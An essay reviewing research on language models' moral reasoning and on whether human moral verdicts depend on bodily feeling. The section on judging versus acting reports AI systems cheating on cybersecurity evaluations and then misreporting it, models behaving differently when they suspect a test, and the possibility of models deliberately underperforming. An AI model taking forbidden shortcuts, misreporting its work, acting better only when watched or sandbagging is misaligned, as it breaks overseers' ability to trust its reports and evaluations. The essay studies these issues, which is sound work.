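Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar raised a more basic problem in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. The experts' marking guides listed everything that a good analysis might contain, but the models had written analyses, and a sensible analysis doesn't include everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write marking guides too. For 100 of the cases, Claude Opus 4.6's guides covered 89.0% of the content of the experts' guides, while its ordinary answers to the same cases had scored 70.9%. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.2% to 88.0%.

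This is a fairer comparison, but very small models did almost as well. Guides from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81.2% of the experts' content, compared with 54.4% for its ordinary answers. Perhaps even a small model contains most of the knowledge relevant to a typical dilemma, or perhaps any long list of sensible considerations will overlap heavily with an expert's list. Zhu and Lazar favour the first explanation and treat organising this knowledge into a good argument as a further ability.

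The models and the experts also left out different things. In 100 cases chosen to favour the experts, the models' guides contained more than twice as many unmatched considerations (ones missing from the other guide) as the experts'. But a large share of the models' unmatched considerations were about how to reason or present an answer, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way. The experts more often added concrete effects on an institution or on someone's career, reputation or relationships. The differences were modest (the experts had 152 unmatched criteria about careers, money and reputation, and the models had 85), but they are what one would expect if living among other people makes such effects easier to think of.

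Zhu and Lazar then had two language models check the experts' criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, which ask for criteria that most good answers would meet. The models rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria were faulty because they combined two demands. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, and part of the rise may come from giving less credit for specific detail. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the revised test hardly distinguishes between them.

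Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". That seems right for finding relevant considerations. The evidence is weaker for reaching a conclusion that follows from them, which Zhu and Lazar say their method can't assess. No one has given human experts the models' original task, so it is still unclear whether 70% was a bad score.

### Whether the judgments fit together

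Someone with good moral judgment is also fairly consistent from one case to the next, and Lazar thinks models have more room to improve in this respect. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choose between pairs of statements as if they ranked everything on a single scale of value, and that larger models do so more coherently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether these findings remain true when the statements change.

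Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models have coherent preferences by improving one of two options in steps. For example, a model might choose between a village getting a clinic and a city getting a new park. The clinic statement would have seven versions, from a barely functioning clinic to an excellent one, and the model would compare each with the same park 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should choose the clinic at least as often each time the clinic gets better. The study paired 100 such sets of seven statements with 30 comparison statements, which gave 3,000 sequences for each model. A sequence failed if the model's preference for the improving option dropped at any step.

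On average, 59.5% of sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 80.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% even with time to reason. GLM-4.5 Base, a text predictor not yet trained to be an assistant, scored 10.1%. The models could usually tell which version was better, ordering the versions correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Time to reason helped every version of GPT-5.4, but a later version of GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

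A sequence fails if it dips even slightly once, though most sequences rose overall. But a model that always chooses the clinic, however bad it is, passes every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat sequences, so its high score may partly reflect preferences too lopsided for the changes to affect. The models did much better on "life and species" than on religion, but results by topic are shaky, since the first category had four ladders and the second had one. Many of the statements were about politics or personal finance, so the study concerns values in general more than moral ones.

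Ajayi and colleagues didn't test any people, but an earlier study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024) did. It examined whether abstract moral values predict judgments about concrete cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the judgments of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and between 17% and 38% for people. Those models are now old, and the human figures aren't very high either. Lazar acknowledges that people are rarely coherent, but he points out that they get help from institutions that hold them to account and from other people who object when they act out of character. If he is right, some of the consistency people show comes from their social setting, which a model answering isolated questions lacks.

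### Judging well and acting well

Even a model with perfectly coherent judgments might not act on them. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied the first. He remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do so. People can also have one without the other. Someone may know exactly what she ought to do and not feel like doing it, or reliably do the right thing without being able to explain her reasons.

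It is easy to judge a written case well because nothing competes with giving the right answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has the task to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five sometimes cheated by breaking rules or taking shortcuts the task didn't allow. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models acknowledged their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

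When people fail to do what they think is right, it is often partly for bodily reasons, such as being tired, frightened or wanting a drink. Models don't get tired, but they can also fail to do what they judge to be right. AISI attributes the cheating mainly to how developers trained the models, since more capable models cheated no more than weaker ones. Training can therefore introduce sources of temptation even though having no body removes some familiar ones.

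### When a model suspects a test

Researchers can study how a model acts by putting it in a situation and watching what it does, but models increasingly recognise such situations as tests. A model that identifies a situation as a likely test may still behave as usual, but researchers can no longer assume that models will mistake tests for real situations. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

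One worry is that models behave better when they think someone is checking, and there is some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

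OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across while working. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Infobae also reports that in 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

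The models' behaviour varied with what they thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because a model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed its behaviour a lot. That may help explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. However, the test and real situations were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample.

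A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore distort the evidence in either direction, but it affects evidence of conduct more than evidence of ability. A driving test, for example, shows whether people can drive but is much weaker evidence of whether they will speed once the examiner has gone. Similarly, a model that recognises a MoReBench case as a test question still shows that it can produce the considerations it lists. The exception would be a model that deliberately does badly, which Anthropic treats as a real possibility in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Records of real use, such as those that Hsu and Arnesen examined, are better evidence of conduct.

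## Experiments on bodily feeling and moral verdicts

Someone who hears that a carer has been slapping a confused patient may feel sick before she has worked out her reasons for condemning it, and many psychologists think that such feelings help to produce the verdict. If so, part of human moral judgment depends on the body, and a purely digital system, such as a language model, has to do without that part or find a replacement for it.

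The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the best-known recent version of the idea in 2001. He argued that moral intuitions, including emotions, cause moral judgments, and that people mostly reason afterward, to defend a verdict they have already reached. In his example, someone judges incest wrong because she feels a flash of revulsion at the thought of it. Before Haidt, the dominant view was Lawrence Kohlberg's, that people reach moral judgments mainly by deliberating.

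In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) distinguish three claims about how feelings relate to moral judgment. Moralization, the boldest, is the claim that a feeling can make a neutral act seem wrong. Amplification is the claim that a feeling makes a wrong act seem worse. Elicitation is the claim that judging an act wrong produces the feeling. If only elicitation is true, someone who felt nothing would judge the same way.

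Most of the experiments use disgust because a bitter taste or a bad smell can cause it when nobody has done anything wrong. This lets researchers add the feeling without adding a moral thought. Anger would be a poor choice, because people usually get angry when they already think someone has done wrong.

### The bitter drink

In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a small drink of water, sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid that most people find revolting. They told the participants the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. The participants then rated how wrong six acts were, including sex between second cousins, eating one's own dead dog, taking bribes and stealing library books.

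In his lecture slides *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes average ratings of about 78 after the bitters, 62 after water and 60 after punch, on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a very large effect for such a small drink. The effect appeared even larger among political conservatives, but there were only 19 of them.

Eleven research teams at universities in the United States and Europe later repeated the experiment with 1,137 people. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined the results. The average moral ratings, where higher means harsher, were 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. People did find the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. One statistical analysis found that people judged more harshly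 after the bitters than after water. But if disgust were responsible, they should also have judged more harshly after the bitters than after punch, and the punch drinkers were slightly harsher.

Ghelfi and colleagues concluded that the idea that a disgusting taste makes moral judgment harsher had little to no support. They also calculated that any real effect was too small for the original experiment to have detected meaningfully. However, about two in five of the participants whose guesses the researchers could check had worked out at least part of the study's purpose, and some of them may have adjusted their judgments to correct for the taste. The analysis of conservatives included only 142 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect in that group, although the difference from the punch condition was again in the opposite direction from the prediction.

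The original paper has problems too. Nick Brown, who checks published research for errors, described them in *From the GRIM archive* (2025). The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of people. If 18 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a whole number divided by 18. The paper reported an average of 1.76 for the punch group, supposedly 18 people, but the nearest possible averages are 1.72 (31/18) and 1.78 (32/18). Seven of the twelve averages in the paper's table failed the test.

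When Brown eventually obtained the data, he found that the paper had swapped the sizes of the punch and water groups, a fairly innocent mistake. 37 divided by 21 is indeed 1.76, and he could reproduce nearly all of the published results. But participants had also rated how appalling each act was, which the paper never mentioned. On those ratings, the difference between the drinks was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .091). Collecting two measures and reporting only the significant one gives researchers two chances of a positive result.

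Brown also noticed that answers to the six questions were not very consistent with one another in the bitter group, and that the standard measure of consistency was negative among its six conservatives. He hints that something may have happened to the data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ghelfi and colleagues found low consistency across their whole sample and negative values in two of their small subgroups. There is also no strong reason to expect someone who judges shoplifters harshly to do the same with people who eat their pets.

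The journal, *Psychological Science*, does not appear to have published a correction or retraction, even for the swapped group sizes. *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the failed replication but no notice from the journal.

### What an effect of 0.11 means

Besides the bitter drink, researchers have used many other things to disgust people, including foul smells and filthy desks. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 such studies, published and unpublished, and found an average effect on moral verdicts of d = 0.11.

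The number d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ from one another. In the largest of the bitter-drink replications, the standard deviation was about 14 points on the 100-point scale, so an effect of 0.11 would be roughly a point and a half. With d = 0.11, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The original bitter-drink experiment reported d = 1.09 for bitters against water, which corresponds to about 78%. An experiment needs around 1,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, and the original had 15 in its bitter group.

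Even 0.11 may be too high. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments are more likely to stay unpublished, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect fell to −0.01. Such corrections are uncertain because they infer the missing studies from the pattern of the available ones. But Landy and Goodwin also treat 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments changed other things along with disgust.

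A more recent meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reached a different result. It reports an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, on a measure nearly the same as d. That average combines experiments with studies that only measured how easily people feel disgust. The effect was 0.30 for disgust that people felt at the time.

There are good reasons to trust the lower estimate more. Salvo and colleagues left out unpublished studies, which are the most likely to have found no effect. They also left out the eleven-team replication, although it had appeared before their search ended in October 2021. Their outcomes included political attitudes and religious values as well as moral verdicts. Butterfill compared the two analyses and also thinks Landy and Goodwin are roughly right. Even an effect of 0.30 would move a verdict by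 only about four points out of 100, which is too little to turn approval of bribery into condemnation.

The stronger claim has nevertheless persisted. *Scents of right and wrong* (2026), which describes an odour experiment on adults and preschool children, opens by stating as fact that bad smells, bitter tastes and unpleasant images make adults judge moral wrongs more harshly.

### Disgust at the act itself

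A person who has just swallowed bitters knows why she feels queasy, so she may discount the feeling when she judges the shoplifter. Haidt's example, however, was about revulsion at the act itself. To test whether that revulsion affects the verdict, researchers would have to reduce it without changing the act.

Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, used ginger, which reduces nausea, to test whether bodily feeling affects moral judgment. As Jessica Tracy recounts in SPSP's *Moral offense or stomachache*, the researchers filled capsules with ginger powder and asked people about acts such as urinating in a public pool or touching a corpse. In two of the studies, people who had taken ginger judged violations of bodily purity less severely. In another, people who were more aware of their bodily sensations normally judged more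 harshly than others, but ginger removed this difference.

This is the best evidence that a bodily feeling contributes to a moral verdict, and it supports amplification. But the effects appeared only for moderately severe purity violations. Ginger may make someone judge the pool case less harshly without changing what she thinks of a nurse who lies to a patient.

The evidence for moralization is weaker. The bitter-drink experiments can hardly test it, because most people already think that taking bribes is wrong. An experiment in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) comes closer. About 200 people read about someone who goes to a crowded festival while ill, and the researchers varied how harmful and how disgusting the illness sounded. Varying the harm accounted for about a third of the variation in how far people treated the behaviour as a moral matter. Varying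 the disgust accounted for almost none, although a pilot study had confirmed that people found the disgusting version more disgusting. People seem to have been responding to the possible harm to other festival-goers.

The claim that wrongdoing elicits disgust has better support, though it isn't always clear that disgust is the feeling elicited. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people who had read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". In other studies, people made the facial expression of disgust when they received an unfair offer in a bargaining game. However, people often say "disgusted" when they mean angry, and they may wrinkle their noses to show others their disapproval.

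Physiological measurements help somewhat with this ambiguity. Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti (2025), in *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors*, reviewed 44 studies of facial muscles, heart activity, sweating and brain responses. They concluded that violations of bodily purity produce reactions close to physical disgust, while social wrongs may produce something more like anger or fear. If that is right, researchers who studied disgust because it was convenient chose the wrong feeling for most of morality. The failed experiments are then little evidence about whether compassion for the woman at the bedside, or anger on her behalf, affects a nurse's decision.

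### People who are easily disgusted

People who are more easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of r = .23. At that level, someone who is more easily disgusted than most people has about a 57% chance of also being more condemning than most, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link was strongest between disgust at sexual matters and judgments about sanctity, the part of morality concerned with purity and degradation.

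This correlation is much better established than the effect of the bitter drink, and defenders of the bodily hypothesis can reasonably ask what explains it if disgust doesn't affect moral verdicts. But the large sample only makes the size of the correlation more certain and doesn't show what causes it.

The influence could run the other way. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often come across disgusting things because somebody has broken a rule, for instance by not washing or by leaving dog mess on the pavement. A severe person pays more attention to such lapses and so may be disgusted more often. Politics could also account for part of the link, since conservatives score higher on disgust sensitivity and, under some conditions, are more punitive.

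The connection may not be specific to disgust or to morality. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (Landy and Piazza, 2017) reports four studies in which sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral condemnation. Disgust sensitivity also predicted judgments with no moral content, including aesthetic ones. Perhaps some people react strongly and give extreme ratings whatever they are judging.

The failed experiments leave one bodily explanation open. A tendency to feel disgust might shape someone's moral opinions over twenty years, even if a mouthful of bitters can't change them in ten minutes. Short experiments on adults are poorly suited to detecting this kind of developmental dependence. Landy's own review, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), still treats the role of disgust as unsettled and proposes several ways to reconcile the findings.

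### Sensing one's own heartbeat

Researchers can also test whether people who sense their bodies more accurately make different moral choices. This approach covers bodily feeling in general, so it doesn't depend on the role of any single emotion.

In *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making, but Affect Regret Rating* (Tamura, Kobayashi and Ohira, 2022), 33 female students in Japan counted their heartbeats for short periods without touching their pulse, while an earlobe sensor recorded the actual number. They then faced six dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save more. In each, they chose what they would do and predicted how much they would regret it.

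Accuracy at counting heartbeats didn't predict the students' choices, but it did predict how much regret they expected in two of the six dilemmas. In one, the more accurate students expected less regret if they refused to sacrifice anyone. In the other, they expected more regret if they made the sacrifice, though the statistical support for that difference between the choices was only marginal. Both results fit the idea that sensing one's body makes harming someone feel worse, even when it doesn't change the decision. With so many comparisons and so few people, either result could also be due to chance.

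The lack of an effect on choices isn't strong evidence either. A study of this size will usually miss any correlation much below 0.5. The heartbeat-counting task is also crude, because a student who knows that her pulse is usually about 70 beats a minute can do well by counting seconds.

Cui and Nakano (2024), in *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making*, used a signal that doesn't depend on what people notice, the small electrical response the brain produces each time the heart beats. The response is too faint to see after a single beat, so researchers average it over hundreds. Cui and Nakano recorded it while students at Osaka University read 36 dilemmas and decided what to do. Twenty-five students made enough choices of both kinds for the analysis.

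The brain's response to each heartbeat was larger when students later refused to harm one person for the sake of several. The difference appeared while they were still reading, about a tenth of a second after each heartbeat, and again at another part of the scalp while they were deciding. Their heart rates did not differ, so the brain seems to have been responding differently to similar heartbeats.

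Cui and Nakano acknowledge that they established only a correlation, although the paper's title claims an influence. The difference came before the choice but need not have caused it. A student who is already leaning towards refusing may become tense while reading, and that tension could change how her brain responds to her heart. Patients whose illness or injury has reduced their bodily feedback are a better test, because in them the signal itself has changed.

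### Pushing and flipping switches

The best-established finding about bodies and moral verdicts is that people's verdicts depend on how bodies are involved in the scenario they are judging. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people accept flipping the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people reject pushing him, although either action would kill one person and save five.

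The two stories differ in several ways, so Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) varied them one feature at a time. About a third of people approved of pushing the man by hand, and about as many approved of pushing him with a pole, so touching him makes little difference. When the agent instead dropped him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, about six in ten approved. Approval seems to depend on personal force, meaning that the agent's muscles directly produce the impact on the victim.

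Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated these comparisons in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural group they examined. Greene's team had also found that personal force matters more when the agent uses the victim's death as a means of saving the others, but the 2022 evidence for this was inconclusive outside Western countries. Cui and Nakano's students also chose to sacrifice one person less often when the harm was direct and physical (59% of dilemmas) than when it was indirect (73%).

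This effect has held up in the kind of test that the bitter drink effect failed. But the participants only sit and read, without pushing anyone, and only the description changes. The results may not show how people would respond to a real man on a real bridge.

Greene thinks that imagining shoving someone provokes immediate alarm, which people who favour saving the five have to override by reasoning. The reader's body might still be involved, if imagining a shove produces a faint version of what they would feel when actually shoving someone. Cui and Nakano expected this to produce a larger brain response to the heartbeat in the dilemmas with direct harm, but found no difference.

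Greene's account also predicts that people who are rushed or distracted will reject the sacrifice more often, because they are less able to override their emotional response. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled studies of about 14,000 people who judged such dilemmas under these and similar conditions. The overall effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, nor was it significant in dilemmas with personal force. Neither result refutes the emotional explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

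The alternative is that people only need to know about bodies. They know that shoving a man means standing close to him and pushing against his weight while he struggles, and they know what sort of person finds that easy. Stories, novels and court reports contain all of this, so a language model can learn it. If a model judged pushing the man more harshly than pulling the switch, that would show that a learner without a body can acquire the distinction. It wouldn't show how people acquire it, and the model might only be repeating a human pattern without having a reason for the judgment.

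It is also debatable whether an agent without this aversion would lack any moral competence. Greene doubts that muscular force matters morally in itself, since the man also dies if he falls through a trapdoor. A nurse who would never force a pill between the woman's teeth may find it much easier to crush one into her yoghurt, though both acts override the woman's refusal. The nurse's reluctance to use force protects the woman only from the first.

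A reluctance that works only some of the time is still worth having. A purely digital system that controls a pill dispenser, a door lock or the kitchen's orders acts only by operating switches, so it needs to object to the yoghurt for the right reason, which is that the woman said no.

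## Moral judgment in people with reduced bodily feedback

Some illnesses and injuries permanently cut off part of what the brain receives from the body. They are a stronger test of whether moral judgment needs bodily feeling than a bitter drink, which changes what a healthy person feels for only a few minutes. If a nurse stops pressing a patient to take a pill because of a sinking feeling in the nurse's own stomach, we would expect a nurse who could no longer have that feeling to act differently.

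### The somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the best-known account of how such a feeling could guide a decision, the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). For example, the nurse may once have talked a reluctant patient into taking a pill that made him very ill. She felt dreadful, and on Damasio's account her brain stored a link between that kind of situation and her body's reaction. When the woman refuses her medicine, the similarity sets off the reaction again. The nurse's palms sweat, her stomach tightens, and nerves carry signals of these changes back to her brain. The resulting feeling inclines her against insisting before she thinks the matter over, though she can still do so.

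Damasio illustrated this route with a squirrel that "saw the cat, was jolted by the body state, and ran". The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls quotes the passage in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* and considers the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion rather overwhelming. It also isn't obvious what the bodily reaction adds, since the squirrel's brain must register the cat as dangerous before its body reacts.

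In Damasio's hypothesis, the brain can also bypass the body. Once it has learned the link, it can go into the state that the bodily reaction would have caused, without the body reacting. Damasio called this shortcut the "as-if body loop". According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey that summarises the hypothesis, the brain takes the shortcut more often than not.

Much of the evidence for somatic markers comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from several decks. Some decks pay large sums but lose money in the long run, while others pay less but make money overall. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the good decks and start to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, sweated when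 they won or lost but never began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck.

Critics of the gambling experiments argue that players may simply work out which decks pay best, and that it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports the reply that neither objection is fatal and that other kinds of data also support the hypothesis.

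If decisions depend on the route through the body, people who have lost bodily feedback should gamble badly and have trouble dealing with others. If the shortcut is enough, people who lost the feedback late in life should manage well, because their brains learned the links while their bodies still supplied the signals. People who never had the feedback might struggle even with the shortcut, since their brains would have had no bodily reactions to learn from. Damage to the region that stores the links should disrupt both routes.

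Having two routes also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute bad decisions to the missing feedback and good ones to the shortcut. But by appealing to the shortcut, they make the large concession that an adult can decide well without a bodily reaction at the time.

### Pure autonomic failure

Pure autonomic failure is a disease that damages the nerves outside the brain that control automatic bodily responses, such as sweating and changes in heart rate. It usually starts in middle age. A patient who gets a fright can know that she is in danger, but her body doesn't produce the usual increase in heart rate and sweating.

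In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), Heims and colleagues compared people with this disease to healthy people. The patients did as well as the healthy group on the Iowa Gambling Task, recognising facial expressions, working out what other people think and tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, which may depend more on subjective feeling. Their difficulty didn't seem specific to any one emotion, and the researchers said the finding needed further validation.

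The gambling result counts most against the idea that somatic markers work through the body. These patients' disease prevents the warning sweat that was the main sign of a somatic marker, yet they still learned to avoid the bad decks. Heims and colleagues suggested that the patients had formed their habits of social behaviour before they fell ill, and that their brains might be using "as if" representations. The other tests cover abilities that the nurse uses at the bedside, such as reading the woman's face and guessing what she believes about the pill, but they don't show whether the patients would give the usual verdicts on a case like the footbridge dilemma.

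An earlier brain-scanning study, *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley and colleagues, 2001), did find what the researchers called subtle impairments of emotional responses in patients with pure autonomic failure. The researchers were testing the theory that the brain represents the body at two levels. A region of the brainstem tracks the body in order to regulate it, and higher regions map changes in the body again in the light of experience. The patients differed from healthy people at both levels. The difference in the brainstem appeared whatever they were doing, while the difference in the higher regions depended on the situation.

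The two studies are compatible if bodily feedback contributes more to how an emotion feels than to what people decide. The Japanese heartbeat-counting study found tentative evidence of the same difference between regret and choice. A nurse with the disease might therefore stop pressing the woman when her colleagues do, but feel less awful about having pressed her.

This evidence is limited because the disease is rare, so studies of it tend to be small and could miss a modest deficit. Patients also keep control of their muscles, so they can still feel themselves frown or clench their jaws.

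### Spinal cord injury and locked-in syndrome

A spinal cord injury can stop both sensation and movement everywhere below the injury, which is most of the body if the injury is high in the neck. The brain itself may be unharmed, and it still receives some signals from the internal organs through other nerves.

Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), in *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes*, reviewed 59 studies of thinking and emotion after spinal cord injury. Early research suggested that patients felt less fear and anger, especially if the injury was high up, as one would expect if emotion depended on sensing the body. Later studies disagreed, and some found stronger emotions. In one experiment, patients rated unpleasant pictures much as other people did, and their hearts slowed in the same way, but how much they sweated no longer depended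 on what the picture showed.

One study gave a questionnaire about emotions to 110 people with spinal injuries and 80 without. The injured group scored lower on self-management, such as stress tolerance and impulse control, but no lower on empathy, relationships or social responsibility. Moro and colleagues think that social emotions remain intact because people learned them before the injury, whereas patients have more trouble producing new responses. If so, a nurse with a spinal injury might keep her good habits but find an unfamiliar case harder. The evidence for this is thin, because participants described themselves and because paralysis brings new stress, which could itself have lowered their scores.

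A more direct experiment asked participants to watch videos of painful things happening to someone's hand or foot. People with spinal injuries gave similar verbal judgments of the pain to other participants, but their frowning muscles reacted less and their automatic bodily responses were weaker. This is a problem for the view that seeing someone's pain partly consists in flinching slightly oneself, since these people flinched less and still gave the usual answers. A defender of that view could reply that the answers came from general knowledge about pain and that the perception itself had changed. To test this reply, researchers would need to measure something that general knowledge can't supply, such as how quickly participants notice a slight wince.

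Many of the studies also found problems with attention, memory and flexible thinking. Moro and colleagues take this as support for the view that mental life depends on the body, but they call the results insufficient and unclear. People with spinal injuries often sleep badly, have low blood pressure and take several medicines, and about a quarter have depression. Any of these could affect how well they think.

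The evidence is stronger for abilities that obviously concern the body. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* (Moro, Scandola and Aglioti, 2022) describes changes in how patients perceive bodies, actions and the space around them. These changes often affect only the parts of the body that have lost their connection to the brain, so general illness or low mood can't easily explain them. Injury can also bring new skills. In one experiment, people watched videos of someone in a wheelchair trying to get up a step and predicted whether the attempt would succeed. Wheelchair users did better than physiotherapists who had worked with such patients for years. This kind of knowledge helps when the nurse has to judge whether the woman can get to the bathroom alone, but not when she has to decide whether to tell the daughter about the pill.

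Locked-in syndrome is a poor test of the role of bodily feedback, even though it looks like the closest thing to a mind without a body. Damage to the brainstem paralyses almost the whole body, including the face, but sensation survives. Patients lose the ability to act and to show what they feel, and may be able to communicate only by moving their eyes.

In one study, seven locked-in patients had difficulty recognising facial expressions but not emotional scenes. In a similar study, ten people with spinal injuries affecting all four limbs showed the opposite pattern, with most of their difficulty on scenes of fear and anger. Being able to move one's own face may help in reading other people's expressions, but these groups are very small. Locked-in patients also tire quickly, and researchers usually have to give them multiple-choice questions, which are easier than open ones.

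None of the studies that Moro and colleagues list in their 2023 review tested moral judgment. The obvious experiment is to give moral dilemmas to people with complete spinal injuries high in the neck and compare their answers with those of people who have similar disabilities but normal sensation. Until someone does this, the evidence for intact moral judgment after a spinal injury comes mostly from tests of other abilities.

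Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the most common form of motor neurone disease, gradually paralyses people. *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that patients given moral dilemmas chose to sacrifice one person for the good of several less often than healthy people did. But Moro and colleagues excluded the disease from their review because it also damages the brain from an early stage. It also damages the nerve cells that control movement, so studying these patients doesn't isolate the effect of losing sensation.

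### Damage to the brain's own evaluation

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes moral judgments. Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). In dilemmas like the footbridge, the patients were unusually willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several.

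According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such cases, these patients typically give normal answers unless the dilemma involves seriously harming someone with their own hands. In those dilemmas they also decide faster and sweat less than other people.

Accepting the sacrifice may not be a moral failing, since many philosophers would accept it too. A more worrying finding in the same review is that the patients tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect the person's intentions. Suppose a nurse tries to poison someone but picks up the sugar by mistake. Someone who judges only by results will find little to condemn, and will miss what matters most, which is that the nurse intended harm.

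*The role of social cognition in decision making* describes a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Patients with this damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did, and they seem to have reacted more strongly to unfairness. This is hard to explain if they judge coldly because they have lost their emotions. The damage may affect the two kinds of decision differently, since the game involved real money, while the dilemmas only required them to say what somebody ought to do.

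Damage to other brain regions can shift moral judgments in the opposite direction. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports on patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They approved of the sacrifice less often than healthy people and sweated more, a sign of greater emotional arousal.

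The contrast between prefrontal damage and pure autonomic failure suggests that the brain's own evaluation matters more than feedback from the body. Patients with prefrontal damage still respond physically to a win or a loss, but they respond abnormally to some moral cases. Patients with pure autonomic failure lack the bodily responses, yet they made decisions and handled social tasks normally in the tests. The comparison is indirect, because the two groups didn't all do the same moral tasks and brain damage rarely removes only one ability. Still, it counts against the idea that an adult needs a racing heart or a tight stomach each time she judges well.

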